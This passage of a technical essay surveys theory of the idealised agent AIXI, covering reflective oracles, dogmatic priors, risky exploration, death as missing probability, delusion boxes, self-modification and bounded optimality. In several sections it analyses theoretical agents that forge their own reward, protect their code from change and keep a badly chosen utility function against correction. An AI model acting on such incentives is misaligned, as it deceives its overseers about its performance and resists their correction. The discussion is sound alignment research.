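Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property. Suppose both players have just defected, and player 1 thinks player 2 is probably playing tit-for-tat. If player 1 is patient, it should cooperate once and accept the short-term loss, because tit-for-tat would then return to cooperation. But none of the original policies ever cooperates after a defection, and tit-for-tat wouldn't cooperate here either, since the opponent's last action was to defect. The best response is therefore outside the class. If we added it, the players would need best responses to the larger class.

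Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it learns about, as AIXI is.

### Two impossibility results

For a long time there was reason to think that no large class could work. John Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005 apply to repeated games like Matching Pennies, where neither action is always at least as good as the other and a player would benefit from seeing the opponent's choice first. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize these results, no class of policies can have all four of the following properties:

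- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class still contains a policy after a simple change to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every policy that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomizing policy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Some policies that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute have no deterministic version in the same class, meaning one that only ever takes actions the original policy might take. Wyeth and colleagues prove this by listing all machines that can use the oracle as *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on. They define a contrary policy that asks the oracle at each step *t* which action *T*<sub>t</sub> would take, then does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere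 on the list, say as *T*<sub>50</sub>. At step 50, it takes an action to which the contrary policy gives zero probability.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that after adding a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff, the players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other and never reach equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions are worth exactly the same to it, and the random payoffs give an exact tie probability zero. So the players don't randomize. If they could also predict each other, each would exploit the other's choice, but only one of them can win.

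Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules out payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers. That would save the theorem only by excluding almost all payoffs. They also reply that the players' mixture includes machines that sometimes run for ever without choosing an action. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so it can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly the same value. Equilibrium then depends on the oracle producing these ties, as in the one-shot games of the previous section.

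### A class with room for its own learners

Leike and colleagues build a class of environments by fixing one reflective oracle and listing all the machines that can consult it. Each machine reads the history and the agent's latest action, then prints the next percept bit by bit. The oracle divides up any missing probability, so every machine on the list defines an environment whose probabilities sum to one. Without the oracle, nobody could list exactly the programs that always produce a next percept, because that would require knowing which programs halt. The class contains every computable environment and many others.

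The agent gives each environment ν in this class a prior weight *w*(ν), for instance by the length of its program. After a history *h* and an action *a*, the mixture gives the next percept *e* the probability

$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\bar\xi(h)}$$

Here ν(*h*) is the probability that ν gives to the past percepts, given the past actions. The bar over ξ marks the mixture after the oracle has filled in its missing probabilities. The definition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because predicting the next percept requires only the mixture's probability for the shorter history before it. A machine with the oracle can carry out this calculation, at least from below, so that machine is on the list and the completed mixture belongs to the class it averages over. Solomonoff's mixture also belongs to its own class of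 semimeasures, but its missing probabilities are not filled in.

This seems to conflict with the first section's argument that no program can compute Solomonoff's mixture, because a machine with the oracle can also be designed to contradict the mixture's forecasts. The machine queries the oracle on whether the mixture's probability for a 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

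Suppose this contrary machine has a prior weight of 1/1024, which limits the mixture's expected excess log-loss over the whole future to at most 10 bits. Whenever the forecast isn't exactly 1/2, the machine's next bit is certain and the mixture gives that bit a probability below 1/2, so the mixture loses more than one bit. This therefore happens fewer than ten times on average. At every other step the forecast is exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random. The machine's next bit is then random too, and the same limit on the loss forces its odds towards even.

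An agent also needs a policy that is best under the mixture. With the oracle's help, a machine can calculate the value of an action to any desired precision. It plans up to some future step, after which later rewards can add no more in total than the remaining discount weight. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, planning 44 steps ahead leaves an error of less than 1%. But no finite precision can confirm an exact tie. The agent therefore chooses between two actions with a single oracle query, as in the one-shot games of the previous section. The query now compares the expected discounted rewards from taking each action and acting optimally afterwards. If these are equal, either action is optimal and the oracle may choose at random. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but typically no machine with the oracle can compute it.

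Together, these steps solve the problem that AIXI gives zero weight to a world with a second AIXI in it. The mixture is computable with the oracle, and so is an optimal policy for it. If several of these reflective AIXI agents interact in a computable game, each agent's surroundings (the game and the other agents) are also computable with the oracle. Those surroundings are therefore in the class and have positive prior weight.

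### What the 2016 paper left unproved

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies convergence for Bayesian agents with this class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say the earlier paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly.

Kalai and Lehrer's players have a separate belief about each opponent's policy, but the 2016 class consists of environments, each of which combines the opponents with the game. The paper never explicitly constructed a suitable class of policies. According to the paper, every player must also know that the others are Bayesian, which Kalai and Lehrer don't require.

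The missing piece was a single policy ζ (zeta) that represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent. It had to belong to the class of oracle-computable policies and dominate every policy in that class, as the universal mixture dominates every environment. A weighted average of all the policies works if the weights sum to exactly one and a machine can calculate them to any precision. The simplicity weights in AIXI's prior meet neither condition, because they sum to less than one and a program can approximate them only from below. Predicting the next action would then require dividing by an estimate that may still be rising, so the estimates of the prediction could move down as well as up.

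Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a machine *Q* that has access to its own program text. *Q* uses the oracle to find the probability that its oracle-completed version, the policy ζ, gives to the actions so far, and divides by that probability. *Q* never runs a copy of itself, so it doesn't loop.

Each player can now model every opponent as ζ. The player's best response is in the class, so the other players' beliefs contain a grain of truth about that player. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any computable repeated game with known payoffs and visible actions. For every ε > 0, play almost surely comes within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium and stays there.

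This result is surprising for Matching Pennies, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic policy among its best responses and so never needs to randomize. But if the players care little about future rounds, they still end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal odds, though they don't have to start that way. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who has noticed that an opponent in rock, paper, scissors favours rock might naturally play paper instead of the textbook even mix.

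### A fear that never meets the evidence

The theorem assumes that every player knows the rules and its own payoffs. AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in, and the convergence result fails for Bayesian agents that know so little. The failure comes from the prior, not from the presence of other agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy indefinitely.

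Their construction starts with an arbitrary computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They add a hypothesis ν, which predicts exactly what ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After the agent's first departure from π, every reward is 0 for ever, an outcome that Leike and Hutter call hell. For some small number ε, they define a new mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

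This "dogmatic prior" still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so it satisfies the definition of a universal prior.

Suppose ε is 0.1. The added hypothesis then has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, or about 91% of the total. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no percept can change this ratio. The agent assigns 91% probability to getting no reward if it departs from π, and the reward is at most 1 otherwise, so it expects no more than 0.091 from departing. It therefore sticks to π whenever the expected value of doing so under ξ is more than 0.1. Its only false beliefs are about what would happen if it departed from π, and it never corrects them because it never departs.

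Changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when Solomonoff's predictor predicts a computable sequence. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no such guarantee, and that Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends on the choice of universal machine in the same way. Under a suitably different prior, AIXI's score on that measure comes arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

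In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI runs for only *m* steps and has two actions. The universal machine reads the first *m* bits of each program as a key, and at each step where the key has a 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one. All keys are equally likely, so the world receives random actions whatever the agent does, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer.

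Reflective AIXI has the same weakness, even though its class includes agents as powerful as itself. Leike and colleagues show this with two reflective Bayesian agents that play Matching Pennies for ever without knowing the game or that another player exists. Each agent chooses α or β, and agent 1 wins when the choices match. Agent 1's dogmatic prior keeps it repeating α, α, β, while agent 2's keeps it choosing α every time. Agent 1 therefore wins two rounds in three, for an average reward of 2/3, and agent 2 gets 1/3. This isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 could win every round by always choosing α, and agent 2 could win every round by repeating β, β, α in step with agent 1. Neither changes its play, because each expects rewards to stop for ever if it does.

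A player that knew the rules of Matching Pennies would not have this fear. Whatever it believed about its opponent's next choice, it would expect at least one of its own actions to win with probability 1/2 or more, so it couldn't believe that a single departure would make it lose every later round.

The dogmatic prior needs somebody to build the unwanted policy into it, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a much more ordinary example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to 0 forever and divides the rest among the possible steps at which the reward becomes 1, with less weight on later ones. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

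At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward is then 102/103. Another try would have an expected value of at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again. If the rewards start at step 1,000, the agent misses them all, even though no one designed this prior to mislead it.

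### Acting on a hypothesis drawn by lot

Thompson sampling makes a Bayesian agent explore more. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts optimally for that hypothesis, rather than maximizing reward under the whole mixture. It draws again after each "effective horizon", the number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly count because of discounting.

In the dogmatic example with ε = 0.1, each draw has about one chance in eleven of selecting a hypothesis other than the hell hypothesis, and for some of these the best policy departs from the routine. The first reward above zero after a departure refutes the hell hypothesis. More generally, the true environment always keeps some posterior probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and following the best policy for it. If a false hypothesis predicts even higher reward, the agent eventually draws that one too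 and learns that the prediction is wrong.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available shrinks to zero, whichever environment in the class is the true one. AIXI lacks this property. Leike and colleagues easily extend the result to many agents, because from each agent's point of view the game and the other agents form a single environment in the reflective class. An agent whose policy is within ε of the best in that environment is playing an ε-best response to the others. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing such a response converges to 1. The agents needn't know the game or even that there are other agents.

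Wyeth and colleagues prove this with more attention to the technical details. For example, a single oracle has to complete the probabilities of both actions and percepts. The prior weights must also sum to exactly one, because otherwise a draw might produce no hypothesis and leave the agent stuck. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the agents' policies.

The resulting equilibrium is weaker than the one fully informed agents can reach. If the agents know the game and each other's policies, the oracle provides policies that are best responses after every history, including histories that never occur. Agents that have to learn usually don't discover what would have happened on paths they never took, so they may respond badly if they end up on one.

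### When exploration is fatal

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it can still do from its current position. If the agent falls into a trap where every action earns nothing, it counts as optimal because no policy does better from there. Similarly, the equilibrium result holds even if all the players have destroyed their chances of any future reward, because every policy is then a best response.

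Cohen and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. The first assumption is that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. The second is that the agent is asymptotically optimal in a strong sense, meaning that the gap between its value and the best available value goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't reach any means of destroying itself has lost much of its ordinary freedom.

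The proof shows that an agent that is optimal in every computable world must take each recurring opportunity infinitely often. Suppose the agent takes one such opportunity seven times and never again. Another world could behave like the real one until the eighth try, then pay the maximum reward forever. That world is also computable, and it fits the agent's experience equally well. In it, the agent keeps passing up the maximum reward and so never becomes optimal.

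If each try at one of these opportunities carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving a thousand tries is about 1 in 23,000, and the agent never stops trying. It may have to take an action even when it is nearly certain that the action is dangerous. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he can't be certain that he hasn't missed out.

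The theorem is slightly weaker for agents that are asymptotically optimal only on average over time, including those that use Thompson sampling. It guarantees only that the event either happens or stops being regularly available. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss reflective oracles, but the reflective class contains every computable environment, so an agent that explores the whole class seems to face the same danger.

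This makes AIXI's reluctance to explore look less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Leike shows that exploration does little lasting harm if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Under that condition, the average reward per step that an agent using Thompson sampling loses, compared with following the best policy from the start, shrinks to zero. Much of reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption, which suits a video game that restarts after each failure but not an agent that the world can destroy.

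Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee acts on its own mixture most of the time and hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. The mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions, not recognize them as it would if its job were to veto them. Cohen and colleagues expect this to be easier in complex environments, where some dangerous sequences of actions may be ones that people wouldn't recognize as dangerous but would never come up with themselves. The guarantee is modest because Mentee may never discover something valuable if the mentor never tries it. The scheme also needs a mentor who can be trusted to explore safely.

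### Is reflective AIXI underrated?

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and "perhaps underappreciated" approach to embeddedness. They emphasize that the agent is no harder to compute than the environments in its class. Its hypotheses could therefore describe the process that produces its own actions, which AIXI's can't do. They also point out that a limit-computable oracle makes the agent's behaviour limit-computable, which nobody has shown for exact AIXI. They think reflective AIXI might suggest an effective way to approximate AIXI.

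The computational advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an ordinary AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions is also limit-computable. Unlike ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI can learn about agents as powerful as itself, provided they share its oracle.

Wyeth and Hutter see a serious drawback in the fact that reflective AIXI, like AIXI, puts no limit on the agent's computing power. They say this makes it unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent rewrites itself to become more capable. A real agent might do this to think faster or store more, but an agent with unlimited computing power already has all the speed and memory it could use.

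## Can AIXI take account of death, tampering and self-modification?

A reflective oracle gives AIXI better hypotheses about other agents, but AIXI's definition still doesn't let the world stop or change the agent. Several researchers have kept the agent separate from its environment but changed some other part of the definition, so that percepts can stop arriving, the agent can forge them, or something can rewrite its code. Most of these changes work only if the designer chooses the new part well.

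### Death as missing probability

AIXI's definition never mentions death, but it contains something that can represent it. The hypotheses are semimeasures, so their probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step. After a history *h* and an action *a*, environment ν gives death the probability

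$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If only two percepts are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies, meaning that no further percept arrives. A policy picks its next action based on a history that ends in a percept, so the agent takes no further actions either.

Another way to model death is as a trap that the agent never leaves and that returns the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximizes value, the two models are equivalent if the trap gives a reward of 0. They add a "death percept" to the environment, give it exactly the missing probability so that the probabilities sum to one, and make it repeat forever once it has appeared. Because its reward is 0, the death percept adds nothing to the expected reward, and each policy keeps its old value. This zero is implicit in AIXI, because an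 agent that has stopped receiving rewards adds nothing to its total.

### Moving the zero point

If continuing is worth 0.5 per step and stopping is worth 0, the agent continues. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes continuing worth −0.5 per step, but stopping is still worth 0 because a dead agent receives no rewards, so the agent now stops.

This couldn't happen if the environment's probabilities summed to one. Stopping would then lead to a state with its own reward, which would fall by 1 along with the others, from 0 to −1, so the agent would still prefer −0.5.

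Martin and colleagues prove the general result for AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment μ and only has to plan. They assume it always has some action whose value isn't zero. If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to write a shutdown condition that a clever agent might evade. They call the proposal tentative because a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and would need a fairly safe way to destroy itself.

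This new interpretation of the missing probability doesn't change AIXI's formula. It lets AIXI represent its own death, but how bad death is depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale.

### What survival teaches

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to estimate its risks, and it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with a safe twin whose percept probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. Each time the agent survives a risky step, the twin gains weight relative to the true environment, because the percept that arrived was more probable in the twin.

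Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 10% at every step, and the agent starts with equal weight on this environment and a twin that never kills it. Each step the agent survives multiplies the ratio of the true environment's weight to the twin's by 0.9. After ten steps the true environment has about 26% of the weight, so the agent puts its risk of dying at the next step at 2.6%. After fifty steps the weight is about 0.5% and the estimated risk about 0.05%, though the real risk is still 10%.

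Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying converges to zero along the actions it takes. The limit matters little in this example, because the agent has only a 0.5% chance of reaching step fifty and no chance of living forever. But it has a 35% chance of surviving ten steps, and by then its estimate is already badly wrong. The agent applies Bayes's rule correctly, but the only event that would favour the risky hypothesis over its twin is the agent's own death, after which it can't update. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

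The agent loses its fear only of risks that it takes. In a world where one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps if it starts out sufficiently afraid of the cliff. The true environment and its twin produce the same observations and rewards on the safe path, so their relative weights don't change. AIXI therefore goes on believing that a jump might kill it, even as it comes to expect to live forever on the safe path.

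### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may just mean that a program has stopped making predictions.

They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and each distribution divides up the missing probability differently. In the earlier example, the first percept's probability could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. The agent ranks its actions by their worst case within the set. If the first percept is worth 1 and the second is worth 0, the action is worth 0.6.

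Wyeth and Hutter calculate these values with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't sum to one. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the result equals AIXI's usual value. In that case, the worst continuation of an interrupted history is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death.

The two interpretations can disagree if 0 isn't a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction first. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better. If it means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step. That raises the value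 of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, so the risky policy is better.

The ignorance interpretation removes the problem with shifted rewards, because subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst possible reward by 1. But an agent using it no longer treats the missing probability as a chance of dying. The agent is also pessimistic by construction, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that nothing in their interpretation inherently justifies pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

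They also let the designer replace the reward sum with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that differences in the distant future matter less and less. Without it, there may be no best policy. If an agent gets 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*, it should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the designer must also assign a utility to every history that ends early, which makes the value of death an explicit choice instead of a by-product of the reward scale.

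### The delusion box

An agent can also stay alive while its observations stop reflecting the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) put a device called a delusion box between the agent and the rest of its environment, the inner environment. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box. The box can replace the inner environment's output with anything the program specifies, but at first it changes nothing. They assume that the agent has explored enough to assign a high probability to the box's existence.

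They consider four agents with different utility functions and different ways of weighting the future. They present most of their claims as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs.

A reinforcement-learning agent such as AIXI receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. The expected reward per step is more than *P* if the agent uses the box. If it doesn't, the expected reward is less than 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), even if every world without a box gives the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not before. This threshold is 2/3 when *r* is 0.5.

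A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves this value. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that takes three steps and reaching the goal in the inner environment takes ten, the box is the better choice when its probability exceeds 2<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.8%.

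The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. It makes fewer errors learning that it has a delusion box than it would learning everything else about its environment. After discovering the box, the agent can make it print a predictable sequence and has no reason to look at the inner environment again.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. Its utility rises with the number of hypotheses its observations rule out by some future step. Once it knows that it has a box, it learns nothing more about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gives the intuition that an agent can fake reward by manipulating its environment but can't fake knowledge that way. Ring and Orseau's 2011 argument covers only an agent that already knows the true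 environment, and it shows only that this agent won't use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proves that such an agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of ways of weighting the future.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It resists the delusion box because the designer has changed its utility function, but the designer then can't give it any task other than seeking knowledge. Since it no longer maximizes reward, it is strictly speaking a replacement for AIXI, although it keeps AIXI's interface and its mixture over environments.

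Bill Hibbard tried to let the designer still choose the agent's goal. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he defines utility over the agent's model of its environment instead of over its raw observations. An agent that cares about a person's health, for example, gains nothing by making its camera show a healthy person if its model represents the person as ill. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as shooting itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This seems right, but the designer still has to specify which features of the model count as a person's health. AIXI's model is a mixture of arbitrary programs, and each may represent a person differently or not at all.

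### When the world can rewrite the agent

The delusion box changes what the agent sees but not its code. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), describes an agent that can modify its own code, in an environment that can read that code but not change it. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into something that no longer pursues its utility function.

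In their thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent a very high reward for making itself unable to do anything but repeat a default action. Read access lets the environment check whether the agent has done so. The LessWrong forum entry *Simpleton Gambit* notes that a utility maximizer would accept, since the gambit gives it the highest utility available. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with a very low payoff and cannot recover.

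Ring and Orseau's delusion paper goes further and lets the environment write the code as well. The agent's code is then stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. At every step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run, which may be different. If *h*′ is the history after the next observation *o*, the value of action *a* after history *h* is

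$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

ρ is the agent's belief, *w* is the weight on utility at that time, and *u* is the utility function. Each observation *o* contains the returned code *c* and the other information *o*″. The next action is *c*(*h*′), which is whatever the returned code would do, instead of the "max" in AIXI's formula. An agent can therefore foresee that its successor will act badly and try to prevent this.

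Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves in exactly the same way if both agents know the true environment and two simplifying conditions hold: its code can change only into a simpleton that sets the box's output to zero, and the box can forge the reward while letting information about the real world through. The agent then forges a reward of 1 as long as its original code runs and gets 0 once the simpleton replaces it, so it maximizes reward by protecting its code. It still watches the world for threats, but it has no further reason to do the designer's task.

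The prediction-seeking agent has a harder time. It must replace its observations to make them predictable, but to survive it needs information about the world, which causes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent has a similar conflict. It might first seek safety, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it might pursue the goal in the inner environment. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, but it must also keep finding things it doesn't know.

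Giving the environment access to the agent's code closes a gap in AIXI's definition, because the agent can then reason about events that alter that code. How it uses this ability still depends on the utility function its designer gave it.

### When an agent keeps its utility function

If an agent can rewrite its own goals, it might switch to goals that are easier to achieve. Tom Everitt and colleagues describe two models of self-modification in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In both, one part of each action affects the world and the other part changes the agent. The second part chooses the agent's next policy in the first model and its next utility function in the second model. If only one policy is available, the first model reduces to a standard agent that can't modify itself.

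Whether an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a robot values each clean room at 1 and expects to clean six of ten rooms. It could switch to a utility function that scores every room 1, clean or dirty, and would then stop cleaning.

- If it foresees this and uses its present utility function, it compares six with zero and doesn't switch.
- If it scores the future by whatever utility function it will then have, it compares six with ten and switches.
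- If it uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on cleaning regardless, both options score six. It would switch for any small bonus.

Only the first robot reliably keeps its goals. The post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes agents like the other two, whose current goals appear on a screen and may change. One acts as if the goals on the screen will never change, and another maximizes whatever goals the screen will show at each later time.

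Hibbard proves that an agent that judges changes by its present utility function won't modify that function. He requires that a change strictly increase value, so the agent stays as it is if there is a tie. He notes that his result agrees with Stephen Omohundro's earlier argument that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions.

None of this protects AIXI from the delusion box. AIXI's utility is the reward in its percept, so it can forge that reward without changing its utility function. Ring and Orseau note that the box could be used even by a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present goals. The result on preservation also makes a designer's mistakes harder to correct, because the agent has no incentive to change a badly chosen utility function.

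### The anvil

Critics of AIXI have long argued that it might drop an anvil on its own head. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on LessWrong, gives the reasoning. Rob, who speaks for the author and for MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an agent that models itself as separate from the world won't recognize that its hardware could be dramatically damaged, even if it has an accurate model of its own computations. AIXI could correctly predict the readings of a sensor attached to its memory and still not see that its thinking depends on that memory.

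If the argument means that AIXI can't represent its own destruction at all, semimeasure death refutes it. AIXI's hypothesis class includes a program that prints percepts until the agent drops the anvil and then prints nothing. Under that program, dropping the anvil has value 0. If rewards are never negative and AIXI gives the program enough weight, it won't drop the anvil. Reflective AIXI can't represent death this way, because its oracle assigns the missing probability to percepts, but its class does include traps where the reward is 0 forever.

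The argument is stronger as a claim about learning. Xia, the dialogue's fictional defender of AIXI, suggests a careful training phase in which people make small, barely safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. Rob objects that learning by reward is less reliable when a single act can be fatal.

Martin and colleagues' results give a more specific reason for doubt. Suppose two hypotheses agree about every safe lesson, but only one predicts that the anvil is fatal. Training doesn't change their relative weights, so which one AIXI favours depends on its prior. With a prior that favours simple programs, AIXI may well extrapolate from slow arms to a dead agent, but no theorem guarantees it. If the lessons carry a small risk of death, surviving them makes AIXI more confident that such things are safe. People can't learn from their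 own deaths either, so this part of the problem doesn't come from dualism.

Hutter apparently doesn't expect the anvil to matter in practice. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him, he thinks AIXI would watch its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hands when they write, and would form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. That possible exception is a problem for his view, because the anvil would have to hit that part.

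An anvil that only damages the agent is harder for AIXI to represent than one that kills it. AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step, however badly its hardware is damaged. A hypothesis can partly make up for this by ignoring AIXI's actions after the blow and simulating those of a less capable agent instead. AIXI would then expect to lose control, but it would still model itself as an intact agent whose actions no longer have any effect. Ring and Orseau's formula represents the damage directly, because the returned code determines the next action. But the device that runs the code is still outside the world, so nothing in the world can damage it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) changes this by having the environment itself compute the agent.

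## What changes when the environment computes the agent?

In every model so far, something outside the world runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring dropped that assumption in 2012. They first gave the agent a limited computer, then moved its code and memory into the environment, and finally let the environment run the code. Their final definition is simpler than Legg's measure of intelligence, which they started from.

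### The best program for a given machine

Legg's measure, on which AIXI gets the top score, ignores how long a policy takes to compute. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent built to this standard would compute forever and never take an action.

Stuart Russell worked on this problem in 1995, before AIXI existed. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, he and Subramanian object to the usual definition of a rational agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, because finding that action takes time and the world keeps changing in the meantime. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move in each position, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose when its clock ran out.

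Their alternative, bounded optimality, starts from a particular machine and looks for the program that does best on it. The machine runs the program for one time step at a time. If the program hasn't reached a decision by the end of a step, the machine may output a null action. The best program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

where *M* is the machine, 𝓛<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of environments it might face, and *V* is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* there. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold only finitely many chess programs. At least one of them has the best expected tournament results, though nobody knows which.

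Russell and Subramanian find the best program in some simple cases. A mail-sorting machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. The 7-second procedure is more accurate, but it never finishes in time.

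The utility function in this theory belongs to the designer. A program may contain a representation of it, but it doesn't have to.

### A limited agent that rewrites itself

Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas by keeping Legg's range of environments and running the agent on a limited machine. The machine performs at most *t̃* computation steps per interaction and has *l̃* bits of memory for the agent's code and data.

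At step *t*, the current policy π<sub>t</sub> receives only the latest observation. It outputs an action and also the policy π<sub>t+1</sub> that will run at the next step. The new policy may be the same as the old one, or the same with the latest observation written into it, which gives the agent a memory. If π<sub>t</sub> doesn't finish in time, the machine uses default outputs. After a history *h*, the value of the policy is

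$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h a_t)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(h a_t o_t)+V(\pi_{t+1},h a_t o_t)\bigr]$$

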